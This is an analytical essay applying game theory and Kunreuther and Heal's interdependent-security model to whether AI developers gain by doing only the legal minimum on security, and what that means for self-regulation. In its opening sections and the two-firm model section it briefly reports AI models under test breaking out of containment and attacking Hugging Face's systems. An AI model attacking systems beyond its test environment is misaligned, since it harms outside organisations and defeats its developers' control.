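# Whether AI developers gain by doing only the minimum on security, and what follows for self-regulation

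## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

AI developers are the companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They spend money to prevent those models from being stolen and from harming other people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most measures for managing the risks of such models remain voluntary, so developers largely choose how much to spend. A familiar economic argument is that together they will spend too little, because each developer pays the full cost of its precautions while other people get much of the benefit. Each developer would therefore do best to take only the precautions that laws and contracts require.

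Self-regulation means rules that an industry writes, monitors or enforces for itself. If AI developers always gain by doing only the minimum on security, such rules would require them to do things that never benefit them. If they gain only under certain conditions, a shared standard or a credible promise might be enough in some cases and useless in others.

### What a developer has to protect

An AI developer's security starts with protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that nobody can withdraw weights once a company has released them, and a theft could be just as irreversible.

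Developers also have to contain models during testing. An AI agent being tested on finding software flaws, for example, must not reach computers outside the test. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, traces recent containment failures to faulty test environments and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. Separately, developers have to stop customers from misusing models, for example to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They do this by training models to refuse such requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and watching for suspicious users. Finally, they have to detect incidents and report them to whoever needs to know.

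The required minimum is the least protection a developer must provide under law, contract or a binding commitment. It can differ for each of these jobs, and it may be zero. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose some duties on developers, including incident reporting. But according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), no policy on frontier models required a report when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

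Minimal compliance here means meeting the required minimum and doing nothing beyond it. That minimum can be lower than a respectable standard, such as the one the safety nonprofit FAR.AI proposes in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which is that a model should have the known defences against readily available attacks that are already in wide use across the industry. FAR.AI has no power to impose this standard, so a developer can fall short of it and still meet all its obligations.

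### Who pays and who benefits

A developer that adds protection must spend more on salaries and computing power, including the power to run content filters, and the work takes time. Stronger safeguards can also make a model less useful. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may prefer to wait and learn from what happens to its rivals.

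A developer that pays for security gets some of the benefit itself. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company has strong reasons to guard the weights. It gains less from preventing misuse, because the victim of a fraud or a cyberattack usually has no connection to the company whose model the attacker used. Incident reporting may be the most lopsided case, because the company that reports faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its rivals learn how to avoid the same mistake.

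An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and does not enter the firm's own accounts. The externality that matters most here is third-party harm, which is loss from an incident that falls on people or organisations outside the AI industry. A public good is a special case on the benefit side. According to the University of Hawaii's textbook chapter *Public Goods*, the supplier of a public good cannot exclude anyone from it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Public confidence in AI services nearly meets both conditions. A developer that did nothing to earn that confidence still profits from it, and so free-rides on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes failing to contribute to something shared from failing to hold back from something harmful, such as pollution. Weak safeguards against misuse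 are an example of the second kind of failure.

How much of the harm falls on people other than the developer is an empirical question, and models make different assumptions about it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that the company supplying the model bears no liability for accidents and no direct loss of reputation, because it does not fully control what the firms that build on its model do. This is a limiting case, since real developers are subject to tort and contract law. Bengio and colleagues are unsure how well that law can handle harms from AI, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to one design choice and because developers, application builders and users share responsibility.

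Bengio and colleagues treat the whole problem as a market failure. Their account is the closest thing to an official statement of the worry, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advised them, though the panel endorses no particular policy. They write that market dynamics may create "a mismatch between company incentives and socially optimal levels of AI ...". They expect companies to have less reason to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of their examples is non-consensual intimate imagery, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Bengio and colleagues also report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, with limited evidence so far on how well these work in the long term.

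### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. Protection beyond the required minimum costs a developer money and speed.
2. Much of the benefit of that protection goes to others.
3. So no developer gains by exceeding the required minimum, whatever its rivals do.
4. So every developer stays at the required minimum.
5. At that level, society gets less protection than it would be worth paying for.

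The argument is weakest where it moves from the second step to the third. Suppose a measure costs a developer $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, four-fifths of it to other people. The developer's own share of the benefit is $20 million, so it gains $10 million by paying for the measure. A developer gains whenever its own share exceeds the cost, which can happen even when much of the benefit goes to others. The phrase "whatever its rivals do" also needs separate support, because a developer's gain from a precaution may depend on how careful the other firms are, as it does in economists' models of interdependent security. The last step holds only if more protection would prevent more harm than it costs.

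### A game with two developers

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either stay at the required minimum or add protection at a cost of 3. Adding protection reduces a developer's own expected losses by 2. It also reduces its rival's by 2, because an incident at one company damages trust in both. The table shows A's result first and B's second, with zero as the result for each when both stay at the minimum.

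| | B stays at the minimum | B adds protection |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays at the minimum** | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **A adds protection** | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If B stays at the minimum, A gets 0 by doing the same and −1 by adding protection. If B adds protection, A gets 2 by staying at the minimum and 1 by adding protection too. The minimum is therefore A's dominant strategy, the choice that is best for a firm whatever the other firms choose. The same holds for B. When both stay at the minimum, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet both would prefer the bottom right cell, where each gets 1. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a dominant strategy but all would be better off if all chose otherwise.

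Dominance is a strong claim, but where it holds, a player's choice is easy to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player with a dominant strategy needs to know only its own payoffs. Developer A does not have to guess what B will do, and would make the same choice even if it learned that B was trustworthy.

The industry has more than two firms, and for larger groups the same entry describes a public goods game. Each player keeps a sum of money or puts it into a pot. The pot grows by some factor, and all players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. With ten players and a factor of 3, a player who puts in 1 gets back 0.3, so keeping the money is dominant. With two players, the same contribution returns 1.5, so contributing is worthwhile. The number of developers can therefore affect whether each gains by doing only the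 minimum on security, and few companies build the most capable models.

### Three claims that people run together

Critics of the industry's security tend to make three claims together: that minimal compliance is a dominant strategy, that minimal compliance by everyone is an equilibrium, and that the required minimum is too low. "Too low" here means that stopping at the minimum leads to under-provision, which is less protection than would minimise the total cost to society of precautions and harm. The first claim implies the second, because if the minimum is dominant for every developer, then everyone choosing it is an equilibrium. The claims are otherwise logically independent, as small changes to the table show.

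If extra protection still costs 3 but saves its buyer 1, the rival 1 and outsiders nothing, doing the minimum is dominant. The minimum is also not too low, because going beyond it would cost 3 to prevent 2 of harm. A strict enough law would produce this situation, and there would then be no reason to object to firms doing only what it requires.

Doing the minimum can also be dominant for one firm but not for others. Suppose A, a large developer with more to lose, saves 4 by taking precautions, while B still saves only 2. The minimum remains dominant for B, but everyone doing the minimum is no longer an equilibrium, because A gains 1 by taking precautions.

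*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives the clearest case of an equilibrium without dominance. Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which in turn builds a better one. Starting brings a party a benefit of 1 and exposes both parties to expected damage of r. If the damage from two starts adds up, a party gains 1 − r by starting, whatever the other does. At r = 3/4, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 1/4, starting is still dominant, but both parties end up better off than if neither had started.

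Conitzer then assumes that two starts are no more dangerous than one, and sets r at 3/2. If a party's rival holds back, the party should hold back too, because starting would leave it 1/2 worse off. If the rival starts, the damage is coming anyway, and joining in reduces the party's loss from 3/2 to 1/2. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both start and one in which neither does. Conitzer compares the parties to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Once one of them lights candles, the other might as well enjoy some too. This is a coordination game, which has several equilibria and in which the best choice depends on what others are expected to do. A coordination game is called a stag hunt when one equilibrium is better for everyone but risky to aim for alone.

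In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer has a reason to break an agreement with its rivals even when it is sure they will keep it. That reason disappears in a stag hunt once the developer is sure of its rivals, so the hard part is checking that they comply.

Finally, the required minimum can be too low even if every developer exceeds it. If each developer's own saving in the table rises to 4, adding protection pays whatever the rival does. The minimum is still too low, because protection worth at least 6 to the two firms together costs only 3. Developers who exceed the minimum may also add too little protection. If a further measure costs 3, saves its buyer 1 and saves outsiders 10, neither developer will buy it. Proof that developers exceed the minimum would therefore count against dominance, but it would not show that they provide enough protection.

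The kind of game AI developers are playing depends on how likely disaster is and how much they would lose from it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which a player who always takes the unsafe course may lose its entire payoff. If players can choose only between always safe and always unsafe, "everyone unsafe" is the only equilibrium when the probability of that loss is below about 0.515. Between 0.515 and 0.921, "everyone safe" is also an equilibrium, and above 0.921 it is the only one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result for the race to build superintelligence. A party that considers disaster nine times as bad as winning is good faces a prisoner's dilemma only if it puts the chance of disaster below 10 per cent. The structure of these games carries over to spending on security, but their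 thresholds do not, because the games concern whether to build or race at all.

Writers on AI do not all make the same claim. Dasdan (2025) makes the strong one in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, which lists dominance among five conditions for what Dasdan terms a structural tragedy and argues that AI development meets all five. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) more cautiously warns that competitive pressure could cause AI companies to under-invest in safety. The market-failure passage in Bengio and colleagues also concerns under-provision and does not depend on dominance.

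It makes sense to judge the argument in steps, starting with the payoffs, which determine whether a developer can ever gain by exceeding the minimum. Interdependence comes next, because the risk may depend on the total effort of all firms or on the least careful one. The third step is competition, since the table leaves out the advantage of being first to market. The theory then has to be checked against what developers actually do beyond their obligations. It also has to be checked against incidents, because minimal compliance matters only to the extent that more protection would have prevented harm. The record of self-regulation, in older industries and in AI, is relevant to whether companies can hold one another to more than the minimum. The choice among remedies such as liability, insurance and law comes last, because a remedy that suits a coordination game may do nothing in a prisoner's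 dilemma.

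## Working out when doing the minimum is a dominant strategy

The two-developer table took its payoffs as given. To find out whether real firms face similar payoffs, we have to derive them from costs and risks. Kunreuther and Heal did this for airlines in *Interdependent Security* (2002; published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2003). They ask whether a firm has enough reason to protect itself when part of its risk comes from other firms.

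An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but when Kunreuther and Heal wrote, only El Al screened bags transferred from other airlines. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag that held it had started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. Careful screening at Pan Am's own check-in desks would not have stopped the bomb.

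### The model with two firms

In Kunreuther and Heal's original model, an airline either invests in a screening system or does not. For AI developers, investing here means protection beyond the required minimum, and not investing means minimal compliance. This is an adaptation, since Kunreuther and Heal wrote about baggage, computer viruses, fires and vaccines. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) does something similar for AI agents in finance, basing a theorem about under-investment on the externality that Kunreuther and Heal identified.

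Let p be the chance that a failure starts at a firm doing only the minimum and damages that firm, for example because someone steals its model weights. Let q be the chance that a failure starts at such a firm and damages the other firm, so q includes the chance that the failure happens at all. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, was a failure of this second kind. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) describes it as the first publicly documented case of AI systems autonomously attacking an organisation outside the experiment.

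L is what a firm itself loses when a failure hits it, so it includes harm to the public only if the firm has to pay for that harm. Finally, c is the extra cost of going beyond the minimum.

For simplicity, Kunreuther and Heal assume that the firms are identical, choose once and at the same time, and care only about their expected costs. They also assume that extra protection prevents every failure that would have started within the firm, including those that would have spread to others, but none that spread from other firms. In their model, a firm can lose L only once, however many failures it suffers.

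The table shows each firm's expected cost, A's first. Lower is better.

| | B stays at the minimum | B adds protection |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays at the minimum** | pL + (1 − p)qL, pL + (1 − p)qL | pL, c + qL |
| **A adds protection** | c + qL, pL | c, c |

If both firms add protection, each pays c and faces no further risk. If only A does, A pays c and still expects to lose qL through B's failures, while B spends nothing and expects to lose pL through its own. If neither does, each expects to lose pL through its own failures and a further (1 − p)qL through the other's. The factor 1 − p is the chance that a firm has not already suffered a failure of its own, since only then does the other's failure add to its loss.

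### Deriving the thresholds

Suppose first that B adds protection. A then gains by protecting itself whenever the cost, c, is below the expected loss, pL. A firm with no neighbours would make the same calculation.

Now suppose that B stays at the minimum. A's expected cost is c + qL if it adds protection and pL + (1 − p)qL if it does not. Subtracting qL from both leaves c and pL − pqL, so A gains by protecting itself only if c is below pL(1 − q). This threshold is lower than pL because A's protection helps only when a failure would have started at A and none spreads from B.

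Extra protection is therefore dominant if c is below pL(1 − q), and the minimum is dominant if c is above pL. Between those values, each firm does best by doing what the other does, so there are two equilibria.

Both firms do better when both protect than when neither does if c is below pL + (1 − p)qL. This threshold is higher than pL, and when c is between these two values, each firm refuses to pay for protection even though both would benefit if both paid.

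Kunreuther and Heal illustrate the model with p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1000, which are unrealistically high risks but keep the arithmetic easy. Protection is dominant if it costs a firm less than 180, and the minimum is dominant if protection costs more than 200. Both firms gain from joint protection if it costs each of them less than 280.

### Four costs and four outcomes

With those values fixed, the game the firms are playing depends only on the cost of protection. The table gives A's expected cost for each choice. B faces the same costs.

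| Cost of protection | If B stays at the minimum: A stays / A protects | If B protects: A stays / A protects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 280 / 250 | 200 / 150 | Protection is dominant |
| 185 | 280 / 285 | 200 / 185 | Two equilibria |
| 240 | 280 / 340 | 200 / 240 | The minimum is dominant, and both firms lose by it |
| 300 | 280 / 400 | 200 / 300 | The minimum is dominant, and the firms prefer it |

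If protection costs 150, A saves 30 by protecting itself when B does nothing, and 50 when B protects itself too. A therefore protects itself whatever B does, even though part of the benefit goes to B and A can't prevent B's failures. This externality does not stop either firm from doing more than the minimum.

Kunreuther and Heal's example uses a cost of 185. A saves 15 by adding protection if B does too, and loses 5 if B does not, so A should add protection if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that B will. At a cost of 195, A would gain 5 or lose 15, and would need to be more than 75 per cent sure that B would add protection. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* finds a similar dividing line in the range where its race game has two equilibria. When more successful strategies spread through a population of players, "everyone safe" and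 "everyone unsafe" are both stable, and an unstable mixture of the two separates them.

When protection costs 240, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. A saves 60 by staying at the minimum if B does the same, and 40 if B protects itself. Both therefore stay at the minimum, and each has an expected cost of 280, compared with 240 if both protected themselves. A promise from B to protect itself does not change A's choice, because A saves by staying at the minimum whether or not B keeps its word. An agreement would hold only if the penalty for breaking it were more than 40.

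An observer could see both firms doing the minimum at 185 and at 240, so an industry in which every firm does the minimum is not evidence of dominance. The observer can tell the two cases apart only when one firm adds protection and the other responds. At 185 the second firm also adds protection, while at 240 it keeps doing the minimum and benefits from the first firm's protection.

### When the firms agree and society loses

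When added protection costs each firm 300, the two firms' interests don't conflict. Each expects to lose 280 if both stay at the minimum and would pay 300 if both added protection. If the firms merged, the new owner would keep both at the minimum, because an expected loss of 560 is less than a cost of 600.

Suppose, though, that each failure starting at a firm also costs people outside the industry 500. With p at 0.2, this raises society's expected loss by 100 per firm, to 380, when both firms do the minimum. The loss is 300 per firm when both add protection, so society is better off with the protection. The gap would be wider if failures that spread from one firm to the other also hurt outsiders.

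Even if the firms trusted each other completely, shared all their information and signed a binding contract, they would still choose the minimum, because the missing 100 does not appear in either company's accounts. At 185 a credible assurance would be enough, and at 240 an enforceable agreement would be. At 300 no agreement to do more than the minimum would benefit the firms unless someone outside the industry changed their costs, for instance by making them pay for the harm.

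Even a small outside harm can justify protection. Society prefers protection whenever its cost, c, is below 280 plus 0.2 times the outside harm from each failure. If c is 300, the outside harm only has to exceed 100, a tenth of what a failure costs the firm.

Kunreuther and Heal concentrate on harm between firms and raise this problem only briefly. Their example is a building whose collapse disrupts the economy around it. The owner has no reason to take that loss into account, which may justify a building code. They also observe that airlines that could not afford screening even if every airline adopted it would resist any attempt by their trade association to require it. Such airlines would ask the government to pay instead, which Kunreuther and Heal say happened.

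This fourth case may be the most important for AI developers. Misuse mostly harms outsiders, so for some failures that harm could be many times L. A study of only the developers' relations with one another would miss this harm.

### More than two firms

With more firms, the outcome depends on how many victims a single failure can have. Kunreuther and Heal contrast the extremes of a bomb in a suitcase, which explodes once and destroys one plane, and a virus, which can enter one computer on a network and go on to damage all the others.

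In the airline case, a dangerous bag that leaves one of n airlines is equally likely to reach any of the other n − 1. The chance that it reaches a particular airline is therefore q/(n − 1). If none of the others screens its bags, a protected airline avoids all their bombs with probability (1 − q/(n − 1)) raised to the power n − 1. Its expected loss from the others, which Kunreuther and Heal label X, is

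X = [1 − (1 − q/(n − 1))^(n−1)] × L.

In the network case each unprotected computer threatens every other with the full probability q, and

X = [1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)] × L.

In both cases, protection is dominant if c is below p(L − X), and doing the minimum is dominant if c is above pL. With ten firms and the same values as before, X is about 96 in the airline case and about 613 in the network case.

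| | Two firms | Ten firms, one victim per failure | Ten firms, a failure can hit all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection is dominant below | 180 | 181 | 77 |
| The minimum is dominant above | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| All firms gain from joint protection below | 280 | 277 | 690 |

The 2002 preprint contains misprints in these figures. It gives the airline externality X as 19.1, which is the value of p times X. It gives the threshold correctly as 180.9 at first, but later as 80.9. It also reverses the two ends of the middle range.

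Adding airlines hardly changes the result, because each new airline is another source of bombs but also another place for a bomb to go. Adding computers to a network changes it a great deal. As the number of computers grows, X approaches L, and the cost below which protection is a dominant strategy approaches zero. If protection costs 150, each firm in a network of two would protect itself whatever the other did, but a firm in a network of ten would protect itself only if at least seven of the other nine did.

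The second row of the table does not change. In this model, the minimum becomes dominant only when protection costs more than the firm's expected loss from failures that start in its own systems, regardless of how many rivals it has or how easily failures spread. In the network case, there are two equilibria when protection costs between 77 and 200, and a prisoner's dilemma when it costs between 200 and 690. Wider spread therefore makes both problems more common and makes the dilemma much more expensive for the firms in it.

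AI developers probably face both patterns. An intruder who gets from one company's systems into a business partner's may harm only that partner, as a bomb harms one plane. A scandal that turns customers or legislators against AI in general is more like the virus, because it can hurt one developer and still hurt the rest. These formulas treat every unprotected firm as a separate source of risk, and the result would be different if everyone's safety depended on total effort or on the weakest link.

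### Firms that differ, and tipping

Identical firms always make the same choice in this model, but firms that differ may not. For example, if protection costs A 210 and B 170, with everything else as before, doing the minimum is dominant for A and protection is dominant for B.

Differences between firms also make tipping possible, where a change by one or a few firms leads all the others to change too. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), which generalises the earlier model, gives an example with three airlines and a loss of 1000. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10 per cent chance of a failure at home and a 10 per cent chance of harming each of the others. Airline 3 is more dangerous, with a 20 per cent chance of a failure at home and a 30 per cent chance of harming each of the others. Protection costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for airline 3.

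At the start, no airline protects itself. Airline 1 would do so only if protection cost less than 63, because a failure that started elsewhere would so often make its own precautions useless. If airline 2 protected itself, that threshold would rise only to 70. Someone watching these two airlines would see each refuse to protect itself whatever the other did, and might conclude that doing the minimum was a dominant strategy.

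Doing the minimum is not a dominant strategy here, because the best choice for airlines 1 and 2 depends on what airline 3 does. Once airline 3 adds protection, the cost below which protection is worthwhile for airline 1 rises to 90, even if airline 2 does nothing. Airlines 1 and 2 can each add protection for 85, so both do. Their expected costs fall from 433 to 85 each, and airline 3's fall from 352 to 200.

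Airline 3 would not protect itself first without an incentive, because its expected cost would rise from 352 to 390 if nobody followed. Airlines 1 and 2 each stand to gain 348, so together they could easily afford to pay airline 3 the 38 needed to cover the increase. Protection can also spread one firm at a time. If airline 2's protection cost 95 instead of 85, airline 1 would follow airline 3 first, and airline 2 would find protection worthwhile only after airline 1 had adopted it.

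Tipping can happen even when firms are identical. If protection costs 100 for each of the ten identical firms on a network, no firm wants to be the first to protect, because protecting is worthwhile only at a cost below 77. If three firms protect for whatever reason, that threshold rises to about 106 for each of the other seven, and they all follow. When firms differ, however, it matters a great deal which ones protect first.

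In *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003), the firms with the most influence are those that impose the most risk on others, at least where each firm threatens all its rivals equally. It also reports that Kearns and Ortiz found further examples of tipping using data from 49 major international airlines. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) adds that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest to persuade. For AI, this would mean starting with the developer whose failure would do the most damage to its rivals, which may not be the one with the worst security.

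Tipping cannot lead a firm to add protection if the minimum is its dominant strategy, however. Such a firm can join a general shift only if something outside the game, such as a tax, changes its payoffs first. In the two-firm example, if protection costs 240, persuading A to add it would lower B's expected cost from 280 to 200 but leave A paying 340.

### Loosening the other assumptions

The model's least realistic assumption is that developers choose between full protection and none. In practice they choose among many measures, some of them cheap. Suppose the protection that costs 240 consists of two measures, one costing 60 and the other 180, and each removes half of the failures that start within the firm. Each measure saves the firm between 90 and 100, depending on what its rival does, so the firm always buys the first and never the second. Doing the minimum is therefore not a dominant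 strategy, even though the full package is not worth buying.

*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses a game in which two players each choose how much protection to provide for a system they share. Each picks the probability that its own measure will work, and the system is safe if either measure works. The cost rises with the square of that probability, so the first small step costs almost nothing. If safety is worth 100 to each player and a measure certain to work costs 200, each chooses a 20 per cent chance of success in equilibrium. Both would do better if both chose about 33 per cent. The players free-ride on each other and provide too little protection, but both provide some.

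Protection may also stop failures that come from other firms. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds α, the share of incoming failures that get past a protected firm. Kunreuther and Heal in effect set α at 1. If α is 0, a firm whose rival does the minimum gains 280 from protection, because it avoids both its own failures and its rival's. If its rival is protected, it gains only 200. When protection costs 240, the prisoner's dilemma disappears, and in equilibrium one firm protects itself while the other relies on it. With these numbers, the incentive to match a rival becomes an incentive to do the opposite once protection blocks more than a fifth of incoming failures. Heal and Kunreuther place vaccination in this class and show that tipping cannot occur there, because each person who gets vaccinated reduces the next person's reason to do so.

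The result also depends on whether losses add up. If a second failure harmed a firm as much as the first, its rival's carelessness would no longer make its own protection less useful. Both thresholds would be 200, so there would be no range with two equilibria, and protection would be dominant at 185. Conitzer's game about recursive self-improvement similarly becomes a coordination game only when a second start adds no further danger. A developer that has already lost its customers' trust may have little left to lose, but a second theft can certainly harm a company that has already suffered one.

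The basic model ignores the fact that thieves and hackers choose their targets. A visible burglar alarm, for example, sends the burglar to another house. Heal and Kunreuther assume that an unprotected firm becomes a more likely target as more of the others protect themselves. Suppose that B's protection raises A's own p from 0.2 to 0.3. A then expects to lose 300 if it stays at the minimum, so it will follow B if protection costs 240, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

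Hidden protection, by contrast, may also benefit people who lack it. Kunreuther and Heal cite Ayres and Levitt's study of LoJack, a hidden system for recovering stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so they may steal fewer cars altogether, and the buyers receive less than 10 per cent of the total benefit. An AI developer may thus help everyone by keeping its security measures secret, since publishing them may divert attackers to its rivals.

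When both diversion and spread are present, they have opposite effects on how much defenders protect. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) finds that when a moderate number of independent defenders share a highly interdependent system, they may protect far too little, while a large number can come close to the best outcome.

This analysis assumes that firms know their risks. Chan and colleagues point out that deliberate attacks are rare, so the probability of one is hard to estimate. This is one reason they derive it from the attacker's goals instead of assuming it. Security chiefs who disagree only about this probability, p, could reach different conclusions about which game their industry is in. With q and L unchanged and a cost of 150, protection is dominant if p is 0.2, there are two equilibria if p is 0.16, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma if p is 0.1.

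### What a claim of dominance requires

Chan and colleagues assume that protection always costs less than a firm's expected loss from a direct attack. Otherwise, they explain, a firm "will never invest regardless of what other players do". The claim that doing the minimum is a dominant strategy for AI developers amounts to saying that this assumption is false for them, so testing it requires estimates of both the cost of protection and the expected loss.

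Doing the minimum is a dominant strategy when c, the cost of protection, exceeds the most that protection could save the firm. In the basic model, that maximum is pL, the saving when every rival is careful. If protection also blocks failures from outside, the saving may be greatest when rivals are careless, and the claim must hold in that case too. It must also hold for each developer separately and for the cheapest useful measure, not just for an expensive package.

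For a measure that reduces a risk without removing it, p is the size of the reduction. Suppose a theft of weights would cost a developer $500 million and a measure lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. The measure saves the developer an expected $10 million a year. Skipping it is dominant only if it costs more than $10 million a year, so evidence that the measure is "expensive" does not by itself show that skipping it is dominant.

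The relevant cost, c, is what remains after subtracting any commercial gain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the firms that build on a model bear the cost of its accidents, so they are willing to pay its supplier for extra safety training. The paper's example is competing travel agencies that use an AI chatbot to deal with customers. A supplier's c falls by the amount these firms pay and rises by the amount the supplier loses by releasing later.

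In the basic model, doing the minimum is dominant when c exceeds pL. This condition does not include q, so evidence about q does not help to establish dominance. If q is high, so that failures spread easily from one developer to another, the firms have more to gain from joint protection, but each is less likely to protect itself before the others do. A developer with a large enough loss of its own at stake would still follow careful rivals.

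L probably varies most by type of protection. A developer bears much of the loss if its own weights are stolen, so it is hard to defend the claim that it never gains by guarding them better than the law requires. For protection against misuse, L may be small enough that doing the minimum is dominant, while the harm to others may be large enough that society would want much more protection.

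## Deciding whether total effort or the weakest firm determines the risk

Kunreuther and Heal treat each unprotected firm as a separate source of danger. Firms' efforts can combine in other ways, some of which give a firm much less reason to exceed the required minimum. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined in 1983. In the total effort case, safety depends on the strength of one wall to which every builder adds, so the sum of their work matters. In the weakest link case, the enemy will come over the wall at its lowest point, so only the least careful builder matters. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one counts.

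To compare the total-effort and weakest-firm cases, suppose that five identical developers share a risk. Each unit of effort costs 1, and a failure costs each firm 10. With x units of effort, the chance of failure is e^(−x), which is 100 per cent with no effort, 37 per cent with one unit and 14 per cent with two. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the risk depends on how the firms' efforts combine.

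### Total effort

Under total effort, x is the sum of the five firms' efforts. At the margin, effort saves a firm 10e^(−x) per unit, so the firm adds effort until this falls to the cost of 1, when x is ln 10, or about 2.30. A firm adds 0.8 if the others supply 1.5, and nothing if they supply 2.30. The firms' combined effort is therefore 2.30, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of failure.

Each extra unit of effort saves the five firms together 50e^(−x), so their combined cost, including expected losses, would be lowest at a total effort of ln 50, or 3.91. The chance of failure would then be 2 per cent, and the combined cost would be 4.91 instead of 7.30.

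Because the firms are identical, any division of the 2.30 among them is an equilibrium. Even a small difference between them determines which firm supplies the effort. If one firm would lose 20 from a failure, it wants a total of ln 20, or 3.00, and supplies all of it, while the others do nothing. Varian shows that the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always sets the total effort, and the rest free-ride on it. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) studies a similar model with many users who differ only in their costs, and finds that only the user with the lowest cost invests.

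The firm that does the security work may not be the one that can do it most cheaply. Suppose one firm loses 10 from a failure and pays 1 per unit of effort, while another loses 4 and pays 0.5. The first firm does all the work because its ratio of loss to cost is higher (10 versus 8), although the second could do the same work at half the cost.

Suppose the law requires 0.5 from each of the five identical firms. Each firm knows that the other four will supply at least 2.0, so it would choose to add at most 0.30, which is less than the 0.5 it must supply. Doing the minimum is therefore dominant for every firm. The total is 2.5, and the chance of failure is about 8 per cent, four times the level that would be best for the firms themselves. If one firm stood to lose 20, the minimum would still be dominant for the other four, but that firm would raise the total to 3.00.

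A weaker law that required only 0.3 from each firm would not reduce the risk. The firms would voluntarily add 0.8 between them and stop at a total of 2.30, as they would with no law. The requirement reduces the risk only if it exceeds 0.46 per firm, and it has to reach 0.78 to produce the best total.

Adding more identical firms leaves total effort at 2.30, because each firm still compares only its own saving with its own cost. The best total rises from 3.00 for two firms to 4.61 for ten, so the shortfall grows. If costs differ, Varian finds that a larger group is more reliable, since it is more likely to include a firm with very low costs. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) reaches a less optimistic conclusion because its model makes safety depend on average effort, so each firm's contribution matters less as the group grows. If full protection costs 1 and the expected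 loss is 10, no firm in that model protects itself once there are more than ten firms.

A voluntary agreement is also hard to sustain. Naghizadeh and Liu design a system of taxes and payments that produces the best total, but show that a user may prefer to stay out of it. The five firms face the same difficulty. If four of them agreed to do what was best for the four, they would supply 3.69, and the fifth could do nothing and expect to lose only 0.25. If the fifth joined and paid a fifth of 3.91, its cost would be 0.98, including its remaining expected loss.

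### The weakest link

If the least careful firm determines the risk, effort above the lowest level achieves nothing, so no firm wants to do more than the least careful of the others. If that level is anywhere up to 2.30, no firm wants to do less either, because the added risk to it would outweigh the savings. Every common level of effort from 0 to 2.30 is therefore an equilibrium. Each firm's total cost is 3.30 when all choose 2.30 and 10 when all choose zero.

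If the legal minimum is 0.5, all five firms might do no more than that, which would leave a 61 per cent chance of failure and a cost of 6.57 each. But if the other four were at 2.30, a firm would cut its cost from 6.57 to 3.30 by matching them. Doing the minimum is therefore an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, so the firms are in a coordination game.

The highest equilibrium is also the best outcome for the five firms. Raising the common level, x, by one unit costs them 5 and saves them 50e^(−x), and the two amounts are equal when x is 2.30. Varian shows that the highest equilibrium is the best outcome for any number of identical firms. The remaining risk is 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the best case under total effort, because every improvement now requires work from all five firms.

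When firms differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost limits how much effort the others make. If one firm pays 2 per unit of effort instead of 1, no firm will go above 1.61 units, and the chance of failure is at least 20 per cent. The best level for the five together is 2.12. Moving from 1.61 to 2.12 would save the other four 0.29 each and cost the fifth 0.22, so the four could compensate it and still be well ahead. A larger group is more likely to include such a firm, which is why Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow.

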